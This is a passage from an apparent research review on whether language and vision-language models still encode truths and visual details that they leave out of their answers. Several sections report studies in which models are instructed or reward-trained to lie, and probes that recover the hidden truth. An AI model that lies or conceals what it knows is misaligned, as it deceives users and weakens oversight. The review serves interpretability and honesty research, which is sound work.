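In the late layers, the direction evidently pushes the model towards saying the word. In the early layers, the model seems to use it to recognise which answer to avoid. Removing a different country's direction from the early layers raised the failure rate only slightly, so general damage doesn't explain the result. Selecting only items with an initial failure rate of 15% or less exaggerates the ratio somewhat, because a small rate can multiply easily. The prompt never contains the word "France", so this experiment avoids the main weakness of the white-bear probes.

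Finding a forbidden concept inside the model therefore does not by itself show that the instruction failed. The model may need the concept to comply, and erasing it could make the unwanted word more likely. However, the answers here were single words, and choosing another country is simpler than leaving a subject out of a long text.

Researchers could use the same method to test the strict radiology instruction, which told models to mention only the nodule. Using the version of the lens that handles longer terms, they could remove the direction for the collapsed lung from the early part of that range. If the model then mentioned the collapsed lung more often, it must have been using its representation of the collapsed lung to leave it out.

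## Does a model told to answer falsely still encode the true answer?

When a model leaves something out of an open-ended report, researchers can't say exactly what it would otherwise have written. True-or-false questions avoid this problem because each has a known correct answer. If a model is told to answer falsely and the statement is "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", researchers can check a probe against the correct answer, "True", even though the instruction forbids the model from giving it.

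If a model reliably gives wrong answers when told to, that is also evidence that it encodes the true ones. On a balanced set of true and false statements, guessing gets about 50% right, and so does answering "False" every time. A model that gets only 5% right must have worked out most of the answers and reversed them, so the true answers must be present somewhere in the network. This doesn't show how far through the network they persist or in what form.

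### Where the lie takes effect

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) studied LLaMA-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers, in *Localizing Lying in Llama*. They used only easy statements, ones that a much smaller version of the model had judged correctly and confidently. When told to lie, the model tended to begin with "False" whatever the statement was, until the researchers started its answer for it with words such as "Oh that's an easy one!" With the best prompts, it was over 95% accurate when told to be honest and under 5% accurate when told to lie.

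They then trained a probe on the output of each attention head at the last token, using either honest or lying prompts, and tested it on the other kind. In the early and middle layers, some probes transferred with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many fell to about 10%, and the honest and lying probes pointed in nearly opposite directions. Reversing the predictions of a probe with 10% accuracy would make it 90% accurate, so the information is still present in those heads' outputs.

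Activation patching identified the same part of the network. Copying the outputs of all heads in layers 19 to 23 from the honest run into the lying run, over the last 25 tokens, raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Copying the outputs of just 46 of those heads raised it to 83% on the science facts used to select them. On five other topics, the same 46 heads brought accuracy to between 40% and 72%, compared with 65% to 98% for the honest model. On the science facts, patching only the last token gave 9% accuracy, so most of the effect depended on earlier tokens.

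Campbell and colleagues leave open whether these heads carry information about the statement's truth, the intention to lie, or the answer word. If the copied activations came from an honest run on the same statement, they could have carried the honest answer along with the instruction to be honest.

Two later experiments reduce that ambiguity. Yang and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, replacing head outputs in honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B with their averages from lying runs. An average over many statements contains little about any one of them, yet replacing the outputs of a handful of middle-layer heads produced most of the effect on the answer. It also rotated the true-false direction as in a lying run, while replacing those of random heads did almost nothing. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) set 12 of 1,024 heads to zero, which cut instructed lying to the rate of the model's ordinary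 mistakes. Zeroing a head can't give the model the right answer, so these heads probably help carry out the instruction to lie.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob's mistake is to add one to the first digit of the sum. For Bob, the model should therefore accept "23 + 45 = 78" and reject the correct "23 + 45 = 68". It should reject "23 + 45 = 51" for both names, so Bob's answers aren't always the opposite of Alice's.

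The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They scored them with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards gets 0. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

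The ceiling was the score of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts, and the floor was the score of one trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. A harder test used Alice's easy questions for training and Bob's hard ones for testing. There the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap.

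These figures come from the earliest layer where a probe's score on Alice's easy questions was close to its best at any layer. In later layers, Alice-trained probes sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. The model still encoded the truth there, but in a form that these probes could miss. A probe trained on the truth in Bob's own prompts scored 0.862 on his hard questions at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's.

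Mallen and colleagues point out that in Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on those prompts could learn to detect either one.

### What flips under a deceptive instruction?

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. At each layer, they trained probes on the last token before the answer to predict the "True" or "False" that the instruction called for. In Llama, the accuracy of one type of probe was close to chance through layer 8. By layer 16, it was 83% under the truthful prompt, 86% under the neutral one and 79% under the deceptive one.

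The researchers conclude that the factual signal persists and that later layers change which word the model outputs, but their probes can't establish this. They trained a separate probe for each prompt, so they didn't test whether a probe trained on honest runs also works on deceptive ones. And under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe can predict the truth by detecting the planned answer and reversing it. It would be just as accurate if the model encoded only the planned answer.

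They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation as a small number of features from a large dictionary. They averaged the features over all statements in a dataset and compared the averages between prompts. In Llama, the truthful and deceptive averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. In Gemma, the largest shifts came from layer 16 onwards. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Some individual features were active almost only under one prompt, such as one in layer 16 of Llama for the truthful prompt and one in layer 32 for the deceptive prompt.

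These features show where the instruction changes the activations, but not how it affects the model's encoding of truth. Suppose a feature is active for true statements in honest runs and for false statements in lying runs. If half the statements are true, the feature's average activation is the same in both kinds of run, so comparing averages would miss the kind of flip described in the paper's title. It would clearly detect a feature that responds to the words "dishonest AI assistant".

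### The Tokyo statement, layer by layer

A toy calculation shows how a truth signal can survive but look as if it has flipped. In it, two invented numbers summarise the activation at the last token for "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". The first represents whether the statement is true, and the second represents the answer the model is preparing. Positive values mean "True". For a false statement, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Peru", both numbers have the opposite sign.

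| Stage | Honest run | Lying run | Similarity of the true-false directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth worked out | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Answer forming | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Late, truth survives | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.8 |
| Late, truth replaced | (0, 3) | (0, −3) | −1 |

The last column is the cosine similarity between the directions that separate true from false statements in honest runs and in lying runs. If the truth signal has size 1 and the answer signal has size a, the similarity is (1 − a²) / (1 + a²). As the answer signal grows, the two directions go from parallel to perpendicular to nearly opposite, even though the truth signal stays the same.

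Yang and colleagues found this sequence in Llama-3.1-8B. They interpret it as the model retrieving the fact and then transforming its representation. They may be right, but the same sequence would appear if the truth signal stayed unchanged while a separate answer signal grew. They also found the rotation in a task with no lying, where the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint. This suggests that the rotation comes from preparing a different answer, whatever the reason for it.

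A probe trained on late layers of honest runs can't distinguish the last two rows. If the truth is still encoded, the probe would weight the two numbers 1 to 3, based on how much each separates true from false in training. For the lying run, it would then compute 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8 and classify the Tokyo statement as false. The result would also be negative if the truth had been replaced.

A probe trained on honest and lying runs together, with the truth as its label, can tell them apart. The answer signal is positive for true statements in one set of runs and negative in the other, so it is no use to the probe, which has to rely on the first number. If that number is zero, the probe can only guess. (Someone who knew the model was lying could still work out the truth by reversing its answer, but a linear probe can't combine the answer and the instruction in this way.)

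### The same activations, two verdicts

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) ran this comparison on real models. The system prompt gives the value of a flag, either 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

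Each probe read the final layer at the last token of the prompt. The table gives each probe's AUROC for the true value of the flag on rival trials.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
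| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The Llama model in the last row had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the flag, so it wasn't reversing the truth, and its ally-trained probe did not invert. For the other three, a researcher with only the ally-trained probe might have concluded that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

The required answer is the true answer on ally trials and its opposite on rival trials. An ally-trained probe that scores 0.006 on rival trials as a detector of the truth therefore scores 0.994 as a detector of the required answer. The low score alone can't show that the model has stopped encoding the true answer.

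The choice of honest prompt can matter as much. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a range of instructions to deceive rivals and compared two probes on the same rival trials. Both probes were trained on ally trials, one under the instruction being tested and the other under a reference instruction. In the most extreme case, both were perfect on new ally trials, but on rival trials the probe trained under the tested instruction scored 0.080 and the one trained under the reference instruction scored 0.986. A probe that succeeds on honest runs may therefore still fail when the model is lying.

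The perfect scores of the probes trained on both kinds of trial also have limits as evidence. These probes had about twice as many examples. The prompt also stated the flag's value, so the probes may have detected a retained copy of the prompt rather than anything the model worked out. In a second version of the game, the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities. The probe for an instructed Gemma-2-9B scored at chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which a copied word wouldn't explain. But the models lied less reliably in this version. In a repeat run, Gemma gave false answers to only about 55% of rivals' questions, and three attempts at training by reward didn't produce a model that lied reliably.

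So the disagreement over whether the truth "flips" or "survives" is largely about which direction the probe reads. Campbell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues showed that the direction separating true from false reverses. Jayabahu showed that a probe can still recover the truth from another direction after the reversal. Both findings can hold in the same model, as in the third row of the toy table. The evidence favours the view that the truth survives in these short tasks, though it doesn't show that the model still uses the truth in its last layers.

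### Larger models

Most of the recent evidence comes from models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models aren't consistently better at answering falsely when told to. Under the deceptive prompt that Long and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B judged only 10% of simple statements correctly, while the 70-billion-parameter version still judged 60% correctly. In LLaMA-2, however, the smaller versions were worse at lying, so the wording of the prompt probably matters more than size.

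Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama-3.3-70B on true and false statements that followed a request to "pretend you're a dishonest person". They labeled the true statements as lies, because the user had asked for false ones. With these labels, a probe that tracked plain truth would score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation would score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55, which suggests that they tracked a mixture of the two, or neither. The score doesn't by itself show that the truth signal was lost. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But to do well with these labels, it must rank false statements above true ones after the dishonest request, so it can't be tracking plain truth.

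Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had the same model play 15 historical characters. As Darwin, for instance, it should endorse the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. The model always identified itself as the character, but the prompts changed its truth representation little. For every character, the probe's scores fell less for falsehoods the person would have believed than for other falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues read the probe at the end of the statement, not where the model answers, so their result fits the findings of Waldis and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues that instructions have most of their effect where the model answers.

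Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for the attention heads involved in detecting errors and lying on instruction, in models of up to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, 26 of the 72 heads most affected by an instruction to lie were also among the 72 that responded most to whether a user's stated belief was wrong. About one would be expected by chance. Detecting an error and lying on instruction therefore seem to rely on some of the same heads in a model of this size. But those heads may not carry the same signal in both cases. Pandey found that heads involved in judging facts also take part in agreeing with a user's opinions, but write the information about opinions in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one they use for facts.

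### From a false answer to a missing one

A model can't reliably reverse an answer that it hasn't worked out, so an instruction to lie makes finding the true answer part of the task. By contrast, a model told to work up a nodule can do so without ever registering the collapsed lung. Showing that a model still encodes the truth when told to lie is therefore weak evidence that it encodes off-task signals when given a narrow instruction. An instruction not to mention a named concept falls between these cases, because the model may need to recognise the concept to avoid it.

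The reversal probably doesn't carry over to omission either. A lying model has to prepare the opposite of the truth, but a model that leaves the lung out of its report doesn't have to prepare a claim that the lung is normal. A probe trained under the open instruction would therefore be more likely to give a weak reading than a reversed one. A weak reading is harder to interpret because reversing it doesn't recover the finding.

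Direct evidence on omission is scarce. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) finds that current tests of deception overwhelmingly target fabricated content rather than withheld information. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), a probe at layer 35 perfectly distinguished honesty, fabrication and omission when the model was following instructions. But the probe identifies the kind of response, possibly from traces of the instruction itself, not the information the model withheld.

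The problem with training probes on honest runs also arises here. Under the open instruction, a model reports the collapsed lung almost whenever the text contains one. A probe trained at the answering position could therefore learn to detect either that the text describes a collapsed lung or that the answer will mention one, and only the first would still hold under the narrow instruction. To distinguish the two, researchers could train the probe on both instructions together, using texts with and without the finding and labelling each by whether it contains the finding. They would then need to test it on new texts with different wording, since a probe that only recognised the words "collapsed lung" would reveal little about how the model interpreted them.

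## Do vision-language models look at things they are not asked about?

Most vision-language models, which take images as well as text, encode the whole image before the question can influence the encoding. They therefore can't look away from the parts they aren't asked about, as a person counting ribs on an X-ray can.

### From image to tokens

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei et al., 2025) describes how vision-language models usually process an image. Software cuts the image into a grid of patches, and an image encoder turns each patch into a vector. A connector converts these vectors into image tokens that the language model can read, and the question's tokens come after them. LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model, uses a 24-by-24 grid, so each image becomes 576 tokens.

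The encoder never receives the question. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that when the image comes first, causal masking also keeps the question from influencing the image tokens inside the language model. The vectors for a yellow star on a chest image are then identical whether the user asks for a rib count or a full description, so the instruction can only affect what later tokens take from the image.

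But some designs, such as fusion encoders and unified transformers, process image and text together. Ganz and colleagues' Question Aware Vision Transformer (2024) makes the image encoder's output depend on the question. Even in an ordinary model, an instruction placed before the image can affect the image tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the designs of the models in Shin's rib-counting test, so the argument may not apply to them.

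### Attention to the right place

Zhang and colleagues asked whether models attend to the part of an image that a question concerns. Raw attention weights are a poor guide, because some image tokens receive a lot of attention whatever the question. The researchers therefore divide one map of attention by another, patch by patch:

relative attention = attention under the specific question / attention under "Write a general description of the image."

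Both maps measure attention from the position where the answer starts, averaged over a layer's heads. In an invented example, a patch of sky gets a weight of 0.050 under both prompts, so its relative attention is 1. A patch showing a street sign gets 0.004 when the question is about the sign and 0.001 under the general request, so its relative attention is 4. The sign has higher relative attention than the sky even though its raw weight is much smaller.

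The researchers measured relative attention on questions about text in photographs, where a box marks the text that answers the question. They divided the relative attention inside the box by the average for all boxes of the same size in the image. In all four models they tested, this ratio was above 1 in most layers, and it was similarly high whether the model answered correctly or not. Looking in the wrong place therefore doesn't explain most of the wrong answers.

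The models had trouble with small text, though, and adding an enlarged crop of the right region to the original image helped considerably. The table gives accuracy, with small text defined as covering less than 0.5% of the image and large text at least 5%.

| Model | Small text | Small text with crop | Large text | Large text with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12% | 56% | 36% | 46% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39% | 70% | 51% | 57% |
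| GPT-4o | 66% | 76% | 69% | 72% |

People had marked those regions. When Zhang and colleagues instead used relative attention to choose the crop automatically, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy across all text sizes rose from 47.8% to 55.2%, and InstructBLIP's rose from 33.5% to 45.4%. Crops chosen with three separate image-analysis tools raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy only to about 49%. On a test with tiny objects in very large images, crops based on relative attention raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 42.4% to 62.3%.

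Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models find the right place but can't make out the detail. But a crop supplies more tokens about the relevant region as well as finer detail, and either could help. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) used masking to highlight the regions that a model's deep layers attend to. Masking adds no detail, yet accuracy improved in several model families, so some wrong answers probably come from failing to use information the model already has.

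These experiments measure attention to what the question asks about. Relative attention could also be used for off-task objects, because it compares attention under a narrow instruction with attention under an open one. A value below 1 at the star's patches during rib counting would mean that the model attends to the star less than when it describes the whole image. It wouldn't show that information about the star was lost, since that information could still reach the answer through other tokens.

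### Better features than answers

In *Hidden in plain sight: VLMs overlook their visual representations*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared what can be done with an image encoder's vectors with what the full model answers. They joined four encoders to the same language model without changing the encoders' weights. (Yan and colleagues' study of flawed requests has the same main title.)

One task is to match a point marked in the first image to one of four candidates marked in the second. To test the encoder alone, the researchers picked the candidate whose vector was most similar to the marked point's. To test the full model, they asked it a multiple-choice question, then repeated the question with a blank image. The results below are for the DINOv2 encoder.

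| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point across two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match corresponding parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

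The full model did little better with the image than without it, and on two tasks it did worse. Accuracy also dropped in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoders to work with the language model.

To find where the information was lost, Fu and colleagues applied the same similarity tests to the image tokens inside the connector and the language model. Most of the information survived, though on some tasks it declined in the last layer. Adding trained vectors to the prompt helped only slightly, so poor wording wasn't the main cause. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model helped most on most tasks, and on the matching tasks it increased attention to the marked points.

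Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the bottleneck. But their test favours the encoder, because the researchers chose which vectors to compare and how, while the full model had to find the marked points and work out how to compare them itself. The results show that the information was available, but not that the language model had learned a way to use it.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers a possible reason. Models did much better with things that have names than with unnamed things, even where probes found enough information about both. Teaching the models made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap. This fits the J-space results, in which a model's ability to report a fact depended on directions tied to words. A model may therefore be more likely to report a collapsed lung than an unfamiliar shadow that has no name.

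In all these tests the question asked for the visual information directly, so a narrow instruction can't explain the failures.

### Evidence encoded before the question

Veikherman and colleagues estimated what share of a model's wrong answers occur even though it has encoded the right one. They asked about the colour, material or shape of an object in each of 6,074 photographs. At each layer, they converted the image tokens into ranked lists of words and checked whether the correct word, such as "red", ranked above its alternatives. A classifier combined these results. By this measure, evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

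The classifier makes mistakes, so the researchers also added noise to the object and calculated a lower bound:

share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − (rate of "no evidence" on original images) / (rate of "no evidence" on noisy images)

This gives a bound of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The bound assumes that the classifier reports "no evidence" at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as when the object is noisy. This assumption could fail if the classifier relies on associations. For example, a model might encode "fire engine" but not its colour, and "red" could still rank highly because fire engines are usually red. Noise would hide the fire engine too, which would remove the association and make the bound too high.

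Increasing attention to the object's region corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifier found evidence and 12% of the others. This difference supports distinguishing the two kinds of error, but about three quarters of the first kind remained, so increasing attention to the right region often isn't enough to correct them.

This result is relevant to off-task signals because the image came before the question, so the evidence of a traffic light's colour would have been there even if the user had asked about a car.

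*Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) seems to contradict this. In tests with documents, probes on the image tokens scored near the 50% expected from guessing for most models and tasks. But the probes read an average over all image tokens, which can dilute a detail in only a few of them. They also tested for the information needed to answer a particular question. If the image comes before the question, its tokens can hold the document's content but can't reflect what will be asked.

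### Requests that contain a flaw

Yan and colleagues found that models often carry out a flawed request without comment, though they can usually identify the flaw when asked. They also tried several ways of getting models to mention such flaws unprompted. The table shows how often each model did so.

| Condition | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| System prompt to be cautious and question requests | 46.3% | 50.6% |
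| Model may ask a clarifying question | 32.8% | 58.2% |
| Model must ask a clarifying question | 94.6% | 96.3% |

The option to ask a question barely helped o3, because it asked one in only 14% of cases. Of those questions, 99% were about the flaw.

The results for models that were required to ask a question probably overstate the recovery, because the requirement itself suggests that something is unclear. Every request also had a flaw, so the test couldn't measure how often the models would object to a sound request.

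Yan and colleagues used direct questions to show that the models could identify the flaws, but these questions have a related problem. The right answer appears to have always been "no" for missing objects and impossible tasks, and "yes" for ambiguities and contradictions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96% and 76% on the first two types but 18% and 3% on the others, which suggests it tended to answer "no" regardless of the question. o3 scored at least 75% on all four, so its ability seems real. GPT-4o did well on three types but identified only 29% of contradictions when asked directly, slightly fewer than the 32% it mentioned unprompted, so there is little sign that it could identify contradictions it didn't mention.

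Other studies also find that models often fail to point out flaws unprompted. In *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (2025), GPT-4o pointed out 4.71% of flaws unprompted, and models did markedly better when told to check the premises. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models on 3,146 flawed inputs and found an average detection rate of 33.2%. GPT-5.1 pointed out 31.7% of the flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.5 40.2%, and the Qwen3-VL models between 53% and 60%. The detection rate again covers only flawed inputs, so a model that objected to every input would score 100%.

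Li and colleagues also found that reasoning models often identified a flaw in their reasoning but left it out of the answer, as GPT-4o had in the earlier study. In those cases the model had already put the flaw into words, so the omission must have arisen while it was producing the answer.

### Looking for the unrequested object

A small experiment in *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens* comes close to testing whether a model encodes objects it isn't asked about. It asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether an absent object, such as a lamp, was in each of 39 photographs, and the model always said yes. The Jacobian lens's word rankings gave a different picture at the image tokens:

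| Object | Median rank among 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Present in the photograph | 16 |
| Absent, but named in the question | 111 |
| Absent and not named | 430 |

So a dog in the photograph could stay readable even when the model wrongly confirmed that there was a lamp. When the question offered both objects as options, the model chose correctly in 77 of 78 trials. Naming an absent object made that object more readable, probably because the question came before the image. The experiment covers one older model and 13 object categories, and it doesn't show whether the dog was still readable at the position where the model answered.

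In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the lens to the image encoder so that they could read concepts both there and in the language model. In several model families, the encoder's vectors contained both objects and their attributes, and the question changed which concepts were readable in the language model. In the one model they followed through training, concepts became readable early, but the model learned to select them reliably according to the question only later. This suggests that encoding a concept and selecting it for an answer are partly separate abilities.

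No study seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would probe for an unrequested object while the model does a competing task, such as counting ribs, and confirm that the model reports the same object under an open instruction. *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (2025) trains a probe at the prompt's last token under one question, then tests it under reworded or negated questions about images. Researchers could adapt this design to the star by training the probe under both the counting and the open instruction, as in the test proposed for the collapsed lung, and applying it at the last token of the prompt and at each token of the answer.

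If the star is detectable at its own image tokens but not in the tokens of the rib count, that would suggest that information about it never reached the answer. Detecting it in both places would suggest that the information did reach the answer but was not put into words.

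## Can intervening on activations switch a report on or off?

A probe can show that information about the yellow star reached the answering position, but not what kept it out of the answer. To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the report appears or disappears. In the most detailed experiments of this kind, they add a signal to the model's activations, rather than to the text it reads, and ask the model whether it can detect the signal.

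### Finding a planted signal

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models a prompt listing ten words, each with its own label. They added a concept vector to the activations at one of the words in an injected run and added nothing in a clean run. The text was identical in both, and the model had to answer with the label of the affected word or with "none".

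The concept vectors were the same kind as the "aquariums" vector in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, where Lindsey introduced this type of test. The researchers made the injected vector three to six times as long as the original activation. Only the first token of the answer counted, so a model couldn't use odd text it had already written as a clue.

| Model | Right position in injected runs | "None" in clean runs |
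|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These are averages over six sets of labels: digits, letters and number words, each in normal and shuffled order. Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. For each model, Zou and colleagues tested only concepts from the 300 in a large English vocabulary that the model had located best in earlier trials, so most concepts would give lower accuracy. Llama also raised many false alarms. With shuffled digits, it named a position in 87% of clean runs.

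### Gate heads and router heads

At the last token of the prompt, activations begin to differ in the middle layers between runs where the model answers with a position and runs where it answers "none". The activations clearly show which position only a few layers later. Zou and colleagues therefore looked for separate groups of attention heads for these two steps.

To find heads that affect whether the model names a position at all, they gave each head in the middle layers a score and replaced the outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads at the last token. Training then adjusted the scores, but not the model, to change this quantity:

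d = τ log[(1/10) Σⱼ exp(oⱼ/τ)] − o_none

Here oⱼ is the model's score for position label j, o_none is its score for "none", and τ is 0.1. With τ this small, d is roughly the highest position score minus the score for "none". The researchers trained one set of heads for a gate-on patch, which inserts the heads' outputs from an injected run into a clean run to raise d. They trained another set for a gate-off patch, which restores the clean outputs in an injected run to lower d. They call both sets gate heads.

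The researchers found the heads that choose the position by replacing one head's output at a time in injected runs. Most replacements made almost no difference. In the layer where the position becomes clearly readable, one head in Llama and two each in Qwen and Gemma lowered accuracy the most when replaced. These router heads attend to the token just after the injected word. When the researchers forced them to attend to the token after a different word, Qwen named that other word in 63% of trials, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%.

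The next table shows how often each model named any position, right or wrong.

| Run | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Clean, with gate heads from an injected run | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Clean, with router heads from an injected run | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Injected | 62.3% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Injected, with gate heads from a clean run | 18.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% |
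| The same, but with router heads from an injected run | 23.7% | 46.1% | 26.3% |

The last row is the most informative. The router heads supply a location, yet the model mostly answers "none", so a lack of location information can't explain the missing reports. The suppression is incomplete, and the effect is harder to judge in Llama because the clean run has many false alarms.

In another test, the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from an injection at a different word. The models named the router heads' word in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3 to 5%. In trials where the model named a position, it chose the router heads' word about 76% of the time in Qwen, 66% in Gemma and 51% in Llama.

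Zou and colleagues chose the gate heads for their effect on d, so it's unsurprising that the patches push the answers the intended way. Better evidence is that the same heads worked with new concepts, new words and kinds of label that the selection hadn't used, and that random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had less effect. The gate-on and gate-off sets also share 16 to 18 heads, although the researchers trained them separately. By chance, they would share about five in Qwen and eight in the other two models.

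It is less clear that these heads are specific to detecting injections. They might help decide between "none" and any other answer. To check, a researcher could ask the model which of ten words names a colour, allow "none" as an answer, and apply the gate-off patch. If the model then answered "none" even though the list contained "red", the heads would have a more general role in withholding answers, which would make them more relevant to omissions.

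Signal strength alone also doesn't determine whether the gate heads respond. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models located well with ones they located poorly. For the well-located concepts, the main change in the gate heads' keys was only 8 to 22% larger, but the heads' queries aligned better with that change, and the query's component along it was 20 to 80% larger.

### A default answer of "no"

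In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the task closer to Lindsey's. The model has to report in its own words whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. They tested 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B and used another language model to judge the replies. Gemma detected about 39% of the injections and never reported one when nothing had been injected.

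Macar and colleagues traced the answer with transcoders, which are trained to imitate a model's MLP blocks while splitting each block's activity into many separate features. Just before the model answers, some features, called gate features, push it towards "No". Many of these are most active when the researchers have injected nothing. When they do inject a concept, a very large number of other features, called evidence carriers, respond in the layers soon after the injection. Some evidence carriers respond to particular concepts, such as a feature for geological terms that responds when the concept is granite. Together, the evidence carriers suppress the gate features, which weakens the push towards the default "No".

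When the researchers set the gate features to the values they have in runs without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gate features' values from injected runs into runs without an injection made the model claim a detection up to 25.1% of the time. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate feature, but no small group of carriers had much effect on its own.

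The researchers also began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, and let the model complete the sentence. The model named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and still 46.2% of the time after they reset the gate features. Much of the information needed to name the concept was therefore still available when the model would usually have answered "No" without this opening.

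Both studies separate whether the model reports something from what it reports, but they attribute whether it reports to different components. Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered, and switching off whole attention layers barely changed detection. Zou and colleagues changed 32 heads together, which can reveal an effect too small to detect in any one head. The tasks also differ. In Zou's task, attention has to carry the signal from one of ten words to the end of the prompt. In Lindsey's original design, the vector is also present where the model writes its answer, so if Macar and colleagues followed that design, attention would have little to carry. Zou and colleagues didn't study MLP blocks, so both accounts could be right.

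Macar and colleagues also switched reports on. At a lower injection strength, removing the direction that makes the model refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The rate at which the model both detected the injection and correctly named the concept rose only from 4.6% to 24.1%. Adding a trained vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts that were not in its training data, with no false alarms. They trained the vector on 8,000 examples of correct answers, so it may have taught the model a habit of reporting, but it is very unlikely to have contained the new concepts.

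The default "No" seems to come from post-training. Gemma's base model claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B could tell the two cases apart only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Macar and colleagues cite an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which a Qwen model's middle layers showed signs of detection that were normally absent from its answers. When the prompt included an accurate explanation of how such detection works, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%.

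### Is it only anomaly detection?

A model might detect an anomaly without identifying its activations as the source. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding a condition in which they left the activations unchanged and used sentences in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X", to push the model towards a concept.

When the only answers were "injection" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected some real injections but also labelled manipulated prompts as injections. Those wrong labels prove little on their own, because the models had no other way to report that something was wrong. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, "the text was manipulated". Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Gemma mostly chose "nothing". Qwen2.5 72B rarely detected anything with either set of answers. None of the three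 models reliably distinguished altered activations from an altered prompt.

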